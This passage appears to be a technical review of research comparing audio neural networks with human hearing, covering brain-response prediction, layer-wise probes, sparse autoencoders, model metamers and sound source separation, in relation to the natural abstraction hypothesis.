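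These animals also live among similar sounds. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* argues that in all natural environments, the parts of one object tend to appear close together in time. Their shared environment matters less for the natural abstraction hypothesis than their shared ears do, since Wentworth expects convergence only among learners with mostly the same environment. But it means studies of animals rarely show what a listener would do in a world with different sounds.

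Harmonicity is less general than common onset. Cusimano and colleagues describe many everyday sounds as harmonic sounds, whistles or noise. Vowels, the buzz of a bee's wings and the squeak of rubbed glass are harmonic. Crashing waves and shaken coins are noise, and brief impacts resemble short snippets of noise. Bells have distinct partials, but these are generally not multiples of one frequency, so a learner that grouped partials only by harmonicity would split a bell's sound into several sounds. Common onset works for bells, impacts and voices, because an event that sets an object vibrating usually starts many of its partials at nearly the same moment. Any learner therefore has a reason to rely more on common onset than on harmonicity, and Turgeon and colleagues found roughly this balance in people.

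Similar reasoning may explain why Carlyon's listeners could not tell whether two inharmonic partials were moving together. A singer's partials stay at multiples of the fundamental, so they move together whenever it moves. A listener who already detects that the partials are harmonic gains nothing by also comparing their movements. The comparison would help only with sources whose partials glide in frequency without being harmonic, and such sources seem to be rare. On this account, people ignore a real regularity because another cue makes it redundant, and a network trained on the same sounds could reasonably ignore it too.

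Natural sounds don't always favour one cue over another, though. The partials of a voice are multiples of one frequency, and they are also equally spaced. *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* notes that equal spacing explains at least some of how people separate sounds, even when the partials are not multiples of a common fundamental. A network trained on recordings of voices could learn either property and perform equally well on all of them. An experimenter would have to test it with a sound that voices never make, such as Steinmetzger and Rosen's evenly shifted tones, to find out which it had learned.

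## What do audio networks represent at different depths?

Besides testing a network's answers, researchers examine the activity inside it. Some compare each stage with recordings of brain activity, and others train a small classifier on each stage to find out which properties of the sound are easy to read from it. The results agree fairly well that pitch and loudness are easiest to read from early stages and speech sounds from later ones. Neither method has yet shown at which stage, if any, a network assigns the parts of a mixture to different sources.

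### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises a few seconds after neurons in an area become active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a two-second sound gives one usable number per voxel. A network stage gives hundreds or thousands of numbers for the same sound. Researchers usually average the network's numbers over time to match the slow scanner, then compare them with the voxel numbers in one of two ways.

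Linear regression predicts a voxel's response to each sound i as a weighted sum of the stage's activity:

ŷᵢ = b + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₙxᵢₙ

Here xᵢⱼ is the activity of unit j for sound i, and ŷᵢ is the predicted response. The fitting procedure finds the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the measured response and α sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a stage usually has more units than the experiment has sounds, so some set of weights would fit the responses perfectly even if the units had nothing to do with the brain. For the same reason, the score comes from sounds that played no part in the fitting. It is R², the squared correlation between the predicted and measured responses to those sounds.

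Representational similarity analysis needs no fitting. It compares two systems by which sounds each treats as alike. The dissimilarity of sounds i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ lists the activity of every unit for sound i, and r is the ordinary correlation between two such lists. Suppose a stage has only three units. A vowel gives the activities 3, 2, 1, a cello note gives 3, 1, 2, and rain gives 1, 2, 3. The vowel and the cello have a correlation of 0.5 and therefore a dissimilarity of 0.5. The full matrix is:

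| | Vowel | Cello | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cello | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rain | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A brain region gives a matrix of the same shape, however many voxels it has. Suppose its dissimilarities are 0.3 for vowel and cello, 1.2 for vowel and rain, and 0.8 for cello and rain. These values differ from the network's, but they put the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the matrices (Spearman's ρ) is 1. Another stage of the network with the values 1.4, 0.4 and 0.9 would reverse the order and give a ρ of −1. With 165 sounds, there are 13,530 pairs to rank.

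Regression can give a high score to a stage that contains much irrelevant information, because irrelevant units get small weights. Representational similarity analysis counts every unit, so the same stage may score badly. Neither method identifies the property behind a match. In the example, the vowel and the cello note are both harmonic and both steadier than rain, so a network that responded to steadiness could match a brain region that responded to harmonicity. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* argues that, for natural sounds in general, a good score shows only that the features of model and brain are correlated across the sounds in the experiment. Artificial sounds that break this correlation, such as model metamers, give a stricter test.

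### Networks and brains given the same everyday sounds

In that study, Tuckute and colleagues compared 19 trained networks with two sets of fMRI recordings, one from 8 listeners and the other from 20, all of whom heard the same 165 two-second everyday sounds. They also tested a baseline model, a fixed bank of filters that imitates known properties of the auditory cortex without any training. All ten networks that the researchers trained themselves predicted the brain responses better than this baseline, as did about half of the nine from other groups. The rest did worse, some by a wide margin, even though they performed their own tasks well, so doing well at an audio task is not enough to make a network resemble the brain.

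In the 15 networks that beat the baseline, the middle stages best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, where sound information first arrives in the cortex, and the deeper stages best predicted responses in the non-primary areas around it. To check whether this came from training or from the architecture, Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the weights within each stage. The shuffled networks never beat the baseline, and the match between stages and regions disappeared.

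Shuffling worsened predictions of some responses more than others. Earlier research had found that six patterns account for most of the activity in these recordings. Two depend on whether a sound has low or high frequencies, one responds to sounds with a broad spectrum, and the other three respond to pitch, speech and music. Shuffled networks still predicted the two frequency patterns fairly well, probably because the cochleagram already separates frequencies. They did much worse on pitch, speech and music, so the networks' match to those three patterns depends on something they learned.

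The training task also affected how well networks predicted brain responses. Some networks heard the same recordings, each a spoken word over background noise, but learned different tasks. Those trained to label the background sounds predicted the brain's pitch response better than those trained to identify the word or the speaker. Networks trained on speech in noise also predicted brain responses better than networks trained on clean speech. These results fit the convergent abstraction view, that similar pressures produce similar concepts, because changing the task alone changed how brain-like the network became.

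The overall order of stages is more reliable than its details. With either method of comparison, the best-matching stage for a region was nearly the same in both sets of recordings (R² of 0.87 for regression and 0.94 for representational similarity). But the best stages from one method were only weakly related to those from the other (R² of 0.21). Which stage appears to correspond to a particular brain region therefore depends heavily on the method.

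*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 36 models, using the same brain recordings. About half of the models were newer networks that learn without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of a sound. The paper also scored every model on six tasks: identifying musical notes, musical genres, spoken commands, emotions in speech, and two sets of everyday sounds. Models that did better on the tasks also tended to be more brain-like. The correlation was about 0.9 for both sets of brain recordings with regression, and above 0.8 with representational similarity analysis.

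Four very weak models account for part of this relationship. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.7 with regression and to between 0.44 and 0.50 with representational similarity analysis. Among the remaining models, brain similarity was clearly related to performance on everyday sounds but had little or no relation to performance on the two speech tasks. The evidence supports the claim that networks which handle a wide variety of sounds resemble the brain's response to a wide variety of sounds. This claim is narrower than the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Pepino and colleagues see their results as supporting. Both groups of listeners heard the same 165 clips, so the agreement between them shows that the result holds for other people but doesn't test whether it holds for other sounds.

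Training data had a large effect. Pepino and colleagues trained the same network, EnCodecMAE, on audiobooks alone, on music alone, or on varied sounds, and the audiobook version was considerably less brain-like than the others. This may be partly because many of the 165 test clips contain no speech. But even for the brain's speech response, the models that predicted best had learned from a mixture of speech, music and other sounds. Variety mattered more than quantity. Dasheng, a network trained on 272,000 hours of audio, was less brain-like than versions of EnCodecMAE trained on about 11,000. Pepino and colleagues suggest that Dasheng's training videos had too little background sound, because they had been chosen for having closely related sound and picture.

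EnCodecMAE also became more similar to the auditory cortex early in training, although it was trained only to fill in the hidden half of each recording. The similarity rose in all the layers that Pepino and colleagues tracked, and faster in the late layers than in the early ones. Within the first 100,000 training steps, layers 7 and 8 became less like the primary auditory cortex but remained among the closest to one of the non-primary areas. So the division between early and late processing doesn't depend on human labels, although it may still depend on which recordings people chose.

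### Speech networks and the path from ear to cortex

*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) compared speech networks with faster recordings, made with electrodes on the auditory cortex of nine people listening to English sentences. It used simulated neurons for the auditory nerve and the midbrain, which are hard to record from in people. Most of the analysis concerns HuBERT, a network that learns to predict hidden stretches of speech from the speech around them. HuBERT has seven convolutional layers, which each process a short window of sound, followed by twelve transformer layers, which can use the whole recording.

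HuBERT's convolutional layers and first four transformer layers best predicted the simulated nerve and midbrain. The tenth transformer layer best predicted the non-primary speech cortex, where it did 23% better than a baseline of hand-chosen features such as the spectrum, pitch, onsets and speech sounds. But all twelve transformer layers predicted the primary cortex about equally well, and none was significantly better than the baseline. The orderly match that Tuckute and colleagues found with everyday sounds may therefore not hold for speech, or it may depend on the type of recording.

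Li and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each layer's activity various features could explain. The spectrum alone explained 20% at the end of the convolutional layers but less than 3% by the fourth transformer layer. From that layer on, it explained less than the features that distinguish one speech sound from another. Pitch, loudness envelope and onsets were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Similarly, the electrodes that responded mainly to the start of a sentence matched nearly every transformer layer, whereas those that responded throughout the sentence matched the deep layers best. HuBERT thus represents pitch, onset and envelope, the three quantities in the worked example of a note, in most of its layers, at least for one voice at a time.

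The similarity between a network's deep layers and a listener's brain depends on which language each has heard. A version of HuBERT trained on English predicted the brain responses of English speakers better when they listened to English than when they listened to Mandarin, which they did not understand. The gap roughly doubled between the end of the convolutional layers and the tenth transformer layer. A network trained on Mandarin predicted the responses of three Mandarin speakers better when they listened to Mandarin than when they listened to English. A simple model based on the spectrum showed no significant difference between the languages in either group. Wentworth expects convergence only between learners with similar surroundings, so this doesn't count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. But agreement in deep layers may reflect a shared language more than a regularity of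 sound in general.

### Reading pitch, loudness and onsets layer by layer

A probe is a small model trained on one layer's activity. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on every transformer layer of HuBERT and of wav2vec 2.0, a similar network with a different training objective. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that also accepts sound. None of these networks has a simulated cochlea. The table gives the layer where each probe did best, with a dash where the paper did not test the property.

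| Property | HuBERT (12 layers) | wav2vec 2.0 (12 layers) | Gemma-4-12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Loudness | – | – | 5 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's own range | 7 | 5 | – |
| Voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating) | – | – | 7 |
| Boundaries between speech sounds | 4 | 1 | – |
| Starts of words | – | – | 11 |
| Identity of speech sounds | 9 | 8 | 11 |
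| Harmonic or inharmonic partials | – | – | – |

Gemma gives the clearest evidence that a network makes pitch easier to read. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and turns each into a list of numbers by a fixed set of weighted sums. A linear probe could not recover the fundamental frequency from those lists (R² of −0.02), but four layers later it could do so accurately (0.93). The early layers must extract it, because the same note gives different samples depending on where in its cycle the piece begins, and no weighted sum of samples gives the rate of repetition. Pitch then becomes harder to read, with an R² of 0.46 halfway through the network and 0.24 at the end. The R² for loudness peaks at 0.94 and falls almost to zero by the last layer, although Gemma adjusts the volume of its input, which may contribute to the loss.

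The middle layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 seem to represent absolute pitch less accurately than the first layer, but relative pitch slightly better. A probe for fundamental frequency scored about 0.9 on the first layer of both networks and about 0.7 in the middle layers. A second probe, which classified a speaker's pitch as high or low for that speaker, did slightly better in the middle layers than at either end. Relative pitch is useful for following intonation, but grouping partials requires absolute pitch. For example, a partial at 550 Hz fits a voice with a fundamental of 110 Hz but not one with a fundamental of 100 Hz, because 550 is a multiple of 110 but not of 100. If these networks group partials by harmonicity at all, they may be more likely to do so in the early layers.

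Testing a network during training helps to separate what it learns from what it has almost from the start. After only 100 of 650,000 training steps, probes could already find the boundaries between speech sounds with a score of about 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and the final scores were only 0.76 and 0.79. The boundaries depend on abrupt changes in the sound, which even a barely trained network preserves. Probes for the identity of speech sounds started at 0.18 and reached 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. HuBERT is trained in two stages, and the second uses a new network and new prediction targets. The best layer for identity was layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second, and the difference remained when the stages were compared after the same number of steps. The depth at which a property appears therefore depends partly on what the network is trained to predict.

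Other networks follow the same broad order. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung et al., 2025) probed 11 speech networks and found basic acoustic properties in the early layers and more abstract traits in the middle ones. However, information about who is speaking returned in the deep layers of the larger networks, so networks don't always lose detail steadily with depth.

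None of these probes tests harmonicity directly. Voicing comes closest, since vibrating vocal cords produce harmonic partials. But an "ah" also differs from an "s" in loudness and in its balance of low and high frequencies, so a probe could detect voicing without any information about how the partials are related. Inharmonic speech would be a better test. Similarly, the onset probes detect where a word or speech sound begins, but they don't test common onset, which is whether several partials begin together.

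A network may also not use the information that a probe can read from it, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge. Even if it does, it may use that information differently from human listeners. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) tested this with lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. In running speech, each tone affects the pitch of its neighbours, and listeners allow for this by shifting the boundary at which they hear one tone rather than another. Wav2vec 2.0 showed no sign of this shift after training on unlabelled speech alone. When the researchers trained it further with labels and then added probes, the answers for isolated syllables still differed sharply from those of listeners. A network can therefore fail to use pitch as people do, even when a probe can read pitch almost perfectly from another network in the same family.

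### Features that nobody specified in advance

A probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a large set of features from a layer's activity, then describing the activity at each moment as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at which sounds switch a feature on. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In both networks, it described the activity of 768 units using 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

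The natural abstraction hypothesis requires a network's concepts to be discrete. If they are, two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random weights should find much the same features. In HuBERT, 70% of the features reappeared in the tenth layer and 51% in the twelfth, but only 29% in the fourth and 7% in the first. One possible reason is that early layers mostly hold quantities such as pitch and loudness, which vary continuously. A continuous range can be divided in many equally good ways, so two autoencoders may divide it differently.

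Aparin and colleagues also looked for features that HuBERT and Whisper share, and found very few. In each layer for which they give figures, at most 180 of 6,144 features (about 3%) matched. They attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The test is strict, so the result is weaker evidence against convergence than it first appears. Two features count as the same only if they switch on for largely the same sounds, so if one network uses a single feature where the other uses three, none of them may match. Regression would combine the three and could find close agreement.

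Many of the features correspond to sounds people have words for, such as laughter, whispering, sneezing, birdsong and guitar music. Two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the beginning and the end of speech. These are categories of source or event rather than grouping cues. But the automatic labelling would probably miss a feature for harmonicity or common onset, because it relies on a captioning program that describes sounds in everyday terms. The labelling described a feature for the syllable "ba" only as a man speaking.

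Researchers can also test whether a network uses the information it carries by changing its features. Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. By adjusting 100 features, Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of these errors from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Nobody has reported an equivalent experiment in Whisper or HuBERT with a feature that binds partials together. The closest precedent is an experiment in which Chakrabarty and Elhilali removed whole groups of units from a much smaller network.

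For music, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from networks that compress audio into a code. A linear probe on these features chose the right pitch out of 66 between 75% and 87% of the time. It did less well with loudness and brightness of tone, although it had only 20 options for each. Strengthening the features for a chosen pitch moved the reconstructed sound towards that pitch and left it otherwise largely unchanged. But the probe gives only one pitch for each moment, even in four-part chorales, so it can't show whether the code keeps the four voices apart. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) applies similar autoencoders to MusicGen, a network that composes music.

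### Mixtures are the missing test

The fMRI studies provide little evidence about grouping. Listeners heard one short clip at a time and only had to press a button when a clip was quieter than the others. Some clips, such as the music, contain several sources, but nobody varied how their parts fitted together or asked listeners how many sounds they heard. The scanner is also too slow. In Darwin and Sutherland's experiment, starting a tone 32 milliseconds early was enough to separate it from a vowel, and a single number for a two-second clip is unlikely to reflect such a difference.

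The tasks that Pepino and colleagues used to rank the models do not reward separation either. The models included SepFormer, which separates the voices of people talking at once. It did so badly on the six tasks that they left it out, along with three other models, when they rechecked the correlation. A network can evidently be good at separating sounds and poor at naming them, and the reverse may be just as common.

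For *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026), Luo, Zhu and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record brain activity while twenty people listened to talks mixed with equally loud street or playground noise. They gave the same material to AV-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that also takes in video, and compared each layer with the brain's response to four features: the loudness envelope of the speech, the envelope of the noise, the starts of words, and how unexpected each word was. Responses to the two envelopes matched shallower layers, and responses to the two word features matched deeper ones. After further training on noisy speech, the best match for the noise envelope moved from layer 6 to layer 4. Luo and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to separate noise from speech at an earlier stage.

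That interpretation is plausible, but Luo and colleagues simulated the brain responses in this part of the study by passing each feature through a filter they had fitted to the recordings. The simulated response to the noise is therefore a smoothed and delayed copy of the noise envelope, and a layer that matches it may simply follow the noise's loudness. The noise also contained no competing talker, and the researchers did not alter harmonicity, common onset or any other grouping cue.

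None of these studies probes grouping in mixtures layer by layer. Darwin and Sutherland's vowels would suit such an experiment well. A researcher could play a network the plain vowel, the vowel with an added tone that starts with it, and the vowel with the same tone starting 32 milliseconds early. The last two sounds are identical during the vowel itself, so they should produce similar activity then in a layer that comes before any grouping. In a layer that groups as listeners do, the information about the vowel should be the same for the third sound as for the plain vowel, because the early tone no longer counts as part of the vowel.

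## Do networks ignore the same differences that listeners ignore?

Categorising sounds involves ignoring some differences as well as registering others. Listeners recognise the word "water" whether a child or an adult says it, despite large differences in pitch. A representation is invariant to a change in a sound if it stays the same when the sound changes. Probes and comparisons with brain activity are poor at revealing invariances because they cover only the differences among the sounds a researcher chose. Model metamers are artificial sounds that produce the same activity at a chosen network stage as a natural sound does. They avoid this problem because researchers don't have to guess how they will differ from the natural sound.

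The term "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where it means physically different mixtures of light that look identical. Metamers provided some of the original evidence that people see colour with three kinds of receptor. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks that recognise images and speech. The main results for hearing come from a larger study by the same laboratory, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023).

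### How to make a model metamer

The researcher first plays the network a natural sound and records the activity A of every unit at one stage. The researcher then gives the network white noise and measures how far the resulting activity A′ is from the recorded activity:

error = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each sample of the noise would affect the error, then changes all the samples slightly to reduce the error. Training uses the same method to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the sound changes. Feather and colleagues repeated this step 24,000 times for each metamer.

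As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a network stage has a single unit, which adds the energy in a low frequency band to the energy in a high one.

| | Low band | High band | Unit's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural vowel | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Starting noise | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Metamer | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |

Both bands affect the unit equally, so gradient descent raises both by 1.7. The metamer matches the vowel's total energy but not its balance of low and high frequencies, a balance that helps listeners tell vowels apart. Later stages of the network receive only the total, so they can't recover the balance and respond to the metamer exactly as they do to the vowel, while a listener may hear something else.

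The match is only approximate in a real network, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions. The metamer and the original had to produce activity that matched more closely than expected by chance, judged against a million random pairs of training sounds, and the network had to give both the same label.

People then tried to identify the word in each metamer. The metamer did not have to sound identical to the original, because a network trained only to recognise words doesn't have to preserve the speaker's voice, and listeners would notice the change. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise words, people should still hear the right word.

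### What listeners heard

Feather and colleagues tested two networks, each with a simulated cochlea. CochCNN9 has nine stages, and CochResNet50 adapts a deeper design from image recognition. Both had learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty listeners recruited online did the same task, choosing from 793 words. The metamers came from 400 clips of clean speech. Each listener heard only one version of each clip, so they could not learn the answer from a clearer one. With natural speech, listeners did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory experiment, who identified 86% of the words.

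For both networks, people's recognition fell sharply with metamers from the late stages. People nearly always chose the wrong word for these metamers, although the networks still gave the right one. These metamers sounded like noise, and Feather told MIT News that they had no features a person could use to identify a word.

The loss of harmonicity alone cannot explain this result, since people can understand single inharmonic words in quiet. The late stages evidently respond to some patterns as words even though listeners cannot hear any word in them.

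In the 2019 study, Feather and colleagues found a similar decline with 16 listeners. They also tested a network with random weights, and its metamers remained recognisable at depths where those from trained networks did not. This suggests that training creates the invariances that listeners don't share. It also shows that a network that discards little can pass the test easily. A network that copied its input from stage to stage would pass perfectly without recognising anything, so only a failure is very informative.

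### Changing the design and the training

One cause of the mismatch is aliasing. Networks often shorten their representations by keeping only some of the values, such as every fourth one. A rapid fluctuation can look the same as a slow one unless the network smooths the values first, much as a spinning wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards. When Feather and colleagues added smoothing to their 2019 audio network, people recognised more of its metamers, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable.

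Adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable to people. At each training step in the 2023 study, Feather and colleagues looked for a tiny change to the waveform or cochleagram that would push the network towards a wrong answer, then trained the network to give the right answer anyway. Training with waveform changes made metamers more recognisable in four of five comparisons, and training with cochleagram changes helped more in both architectures. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit did not come from noisier training sounds alone. People still could not recognise many of the late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks.

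It is not obvious why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. An adversarial example is a sound that the network labels differently from the original, although people hear no difference. Unrecognisable metamers are the opposite failure, since the network gives them the same label as the original but people hear them as different, so fixing one problem need not fix the other. Among the adversarially trained audio networks, those that were harder to fool did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. MIT News described metamers in 2019 as arguably the more fundamental failure, because nobody designs them to cause mistakes.

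People do not learn to hear from millions of labelled clips, so training without labels might produce more human-like invariances. Feather and colleagues tested this only with images. They used four networks that had learned to give similar representations to different views of one picture, such as two crops of it. People's recognition of these networks' metamers still approached chance at the final stages. The only audio model in the study that had not learned a task was a hand-built bank of filters, and people could not recognise speech metamers that matched only its averages over time. The study did not include HuBERT or similar speech networks.

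### Failures that belong to one network

Networks might differ from people because they all converge on the same non-human categories, or because each has its own peculiarities. To find out which, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the others. They used 17 audio networks, all versions of the same two architectures, with metamers from 144 stages in total. For most of the stages whose metamers people failed to recognise, other networks failed to recognise them too. The 2019 study also found that recognition by people and by other networks declined at about the same depth.

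Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each network ignores some differences that other networks register and that its task does not require it to ignore. Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because metamers from early stages closely resemble the original sound, so almost any listener or network should recognise them. Adversarial training gives better evidence, because it made metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks, as expected if it removed peculiarities of single networks.

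This is some evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The networks had the same kind of simulated ear and learned the same task, but they did not learn to ignore the same differences. If each had relied only on features that all of them used, its metamers would have kept those features and the others would have recognised the words. Wentworth's allowance for narrow learners does not fully account for this, because even a word recogniser should not depend on a combination of features that no other learner uses.

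The same result rules out a stable set of categories that networks share and people lack, which would be worse for the hypothesis. If the peculiarities differ from network to network, whatever the networks have in common may be close to what people use. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with images in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted each image to match several networks at once, switching networks every ten steps. Late-stage metamers from single networks were unrecognisable, but those from a group of four convolutional networks (which build up an image from small patches) were recognisable. Metamers from a group of ordinary transformers were unrecognisable, and those from adversarially trained transformers looked natural but still scored poorly.

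The study counted a metamer as recognisable if image classifiers gave it the same label as the original, so it does not show whether people would recognise the metamers. Matching four networks also constrains an image more than matching one, and enough constraints of any kind will make an image resemble the original. An audio version would need control metamers that match an equal number of units in a single network. If listeners still recognised the metamers of several networks more easily than these controls, the likely reason would be the features the networks share.

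People might have idiosyncratic invariances, as the networks do. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making metamers requires access to the activity and connections of the whole system. Their main argument against it is that several changes to the networks reduced these invariances, so a recognition system need not have them, but people still might.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, have since partly overcome the obstacle in vision. They alter a photograph along directions taken from a network's features and use each viewer's answers to find the smallest change that viewer notices. Viewers were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones, which suggests that the mismatch in this case was worse at the early stages. This is compatible with the results on late-stage metamers, because Kamao and colleagues measured whether images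 looked the same, not whether people could name them. The method can find only invariances along the directions taken from the network, but a similar experiment with sound could compare one listener with another.

### Brain prediction misses the problem

The networks with the most recognisable metamers were not the ones that best predicted brain activity. For each of the 17 audio networks, Feather and colleagues chose the stage that best predicted fMRI responses to everyday sounds, then compared the accuracy of its predictions with how well people recognised its metamers. Across the whole auditory cortex, the correlation was −0.06. In the region most responsive to speech, it was 0.58, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Noise in the measurements limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.8 in both cases. Representational similarity analysis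 led to the same conclusion.

The two tests can disagree because a metamer can keep one feature and lose another that always accompanies it in the natural clips used for brain prediction. A network can therefore predict brain responses well even if its categories include sounds that no listener would put in them.

### Do such strange sounds matter?

Optimised noise is unlike anything in a network's training data, so it may seem an unfair test. Feather and colleagues partly accept this objection. Large networks have more weights than their training data can determine, so many different networks fit the same recordings equally well, and it is unsurprising that they differ on other sounds. Networks trained to recognise speech, judge pitch or locate sounds often match people's judgements of natural recordings but respond quite differently from people to sounds derived from the networks themselves.

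They argue that the disagreement is not inevitable, because sensible changes to design and training reduced it. Adding a preference for smoothness when they made metamers for an image network also helped people recognise the metamers, but less than adversarial training did. Such constraints also defeat the purpose of the test, because some of the metamers' natural structure then comes from the researcher rather than from the network.

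People can understand sine-wave speech, even though it is also far from any natural voice. A sound's strangeness therefore doesn't by itself explain why listeners fail to recognize a word in it, which is another reason to take the test seriously.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the natural abstraction hypothesis is used. The hypothesis can still hold as a claim about how learners classify sounds that actually occur, even if learners disagree about optimised noise. The objection is more serious if the hypothesis is the basis for specifying an AI system's goals. A system that searched for whatever a late stage of one of these speech networks treats as a particular word could end up with noise, since researchers make metamers by the same kind of search. Feather and colleagues expect a similar problem when people use networks to clean up speech recordings.

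### Have newer networks closed the gap?

No published study appears to have repeated the listening test on the newer audio networks, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed. McDermott Lab's *Selected Publications*, from the group that developed the test, includes no metamer paper after 2023. However, CCN's *All Posters* (2026), from a computational neuroscience conference, lists projects under way by Hee So Kim, who uses metamers to study how networks categorise sound events, and Ian Griffith, who studies how to learn human-aligned audio representations without labels.

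Newer networks still seem to differ from people in how they process natural sounds. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) found that voice similarity in large speech networks only partly matches the similarity listeners hear, and that the match depends on the network's configuration. In *From sound to source*, no network fully accounted for how people recognise everyday noises. Neither study used metamers, so the networks could differ from people more than these results suggest, or in other ways.

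Greater scale may not solve the problem. Feather and colleagues' 2023 study included five image networks trained on larger datasets, and people's ability to recognise these networks' late-stage metamers still fell to near chance. Across 26 image networks, those that performed better on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognisable metamers. These networks varied more in their data than in their range of tasks, so comparing them tests only part of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Feather and colleagues suggest that the number of tasks may matter. A network that must identify both the word and the talker cannot discard the voice, and it might learn to represent the two separately.

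## Do networks that separate mixed sounds use the same cues as listeners?

The networks in the metamer experiments learned to name a single word, so their training never required them to separate a mixture into its sources. A source separation network, by contrast, takes in a mixture and returns the waveform of each sound in it. In 2022, two groups ran classic kinds of listening test on the same design of separation network. One concluded that the network had learned the grouping cues that people use, but the other concluded that it relies on harmonicity in a way that people don't.

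### How a separation network works

Most recent separation networks have three parts: an encoder, a separator and a decoder. The encoder cuts the waveform into short, overlapping windows, often of 2 milliseconds, and applies a set of filters to each window. The result resembles a cochleagram, with one row per filter and one column per window, but the filters are learned in training rather than taken from a model of the human ear. The separator then calculates a mask for each source, a grid of numbers showing how much of each entry belongs to that source. The decoder turns each masked grid back into a waveform.

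Suppose that three filters respond to a mixture of two voices with these values at one moment:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Mask for voice A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Voice A (mixture × mask) | 7.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask for voice B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Voice B (mixture × mask) | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |

The network groups two partials by giving the filters that respond to them high values in the same mask.

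Researchers make the training mixtures themselves, so they can compare the network's outputs with the original recordings. But the order of the outputs is arbitrary, so a network could separate two voices perfectly and still appear to fail because it returned them in the opposite order. Permutation invariant training solves this by scoring every pairing of outputs with sources and using only the best one.

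The usual score compares an output ŝ with the true source s:

score = 10 log₁₀ ( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² )

Here α scales the true source to fit the output, so that loudness doesn't affect the score. The fraction is the energy of the correct sound divided by the energy of the error, which is everything else in the output. The two are equal at 0 decibels (dB), and the correct sound has ten times the energy of the error at 10 dB and a hundred times at 20 dB. Researchers usually report the improvement over the unprocessed mixture. A mixture of two equally loud voices starts at about 0 dB, so an improvement of 15 dB leaves the correct voice with about 32 times the energy of the error.

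Earlier programs for separating sounds often relied on cues that engineers had chosen, such as pitch and onset. *Deep clustering* (Hershey, Le Roux and colleagues, 2015) helped to change this by training a network to give each small patch of time and frequency a list of numbers, with similar lists for patches dominated by the same voice. A standard clustering method then sorted the patches into voices. This improved signal quality by about 6 dB on mixtures of unfamiliar speakers, and it showed promise on mixtures of three speakers after training only on mixtures of two. Since nobody had specified the cues, it was no longer obvious which ones such a network used.

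### Grouping cues in a network without a simulated ear

Li, Chen and Seeber investigated this in *Gestalt Principles Emerge When Learning Universal Sound Source Separation* (2022), using Conv-TasNet, a widely used convolutional network for separating sounds. They trained it on mixtures of two sounds, drawn equally from speech, music without vocals, and environmental sounds such as vehicles, bells and animal calls. It improved new mixtures by 11.7 dB on average. They then tested it on artificial tones unlike anything in its training data.

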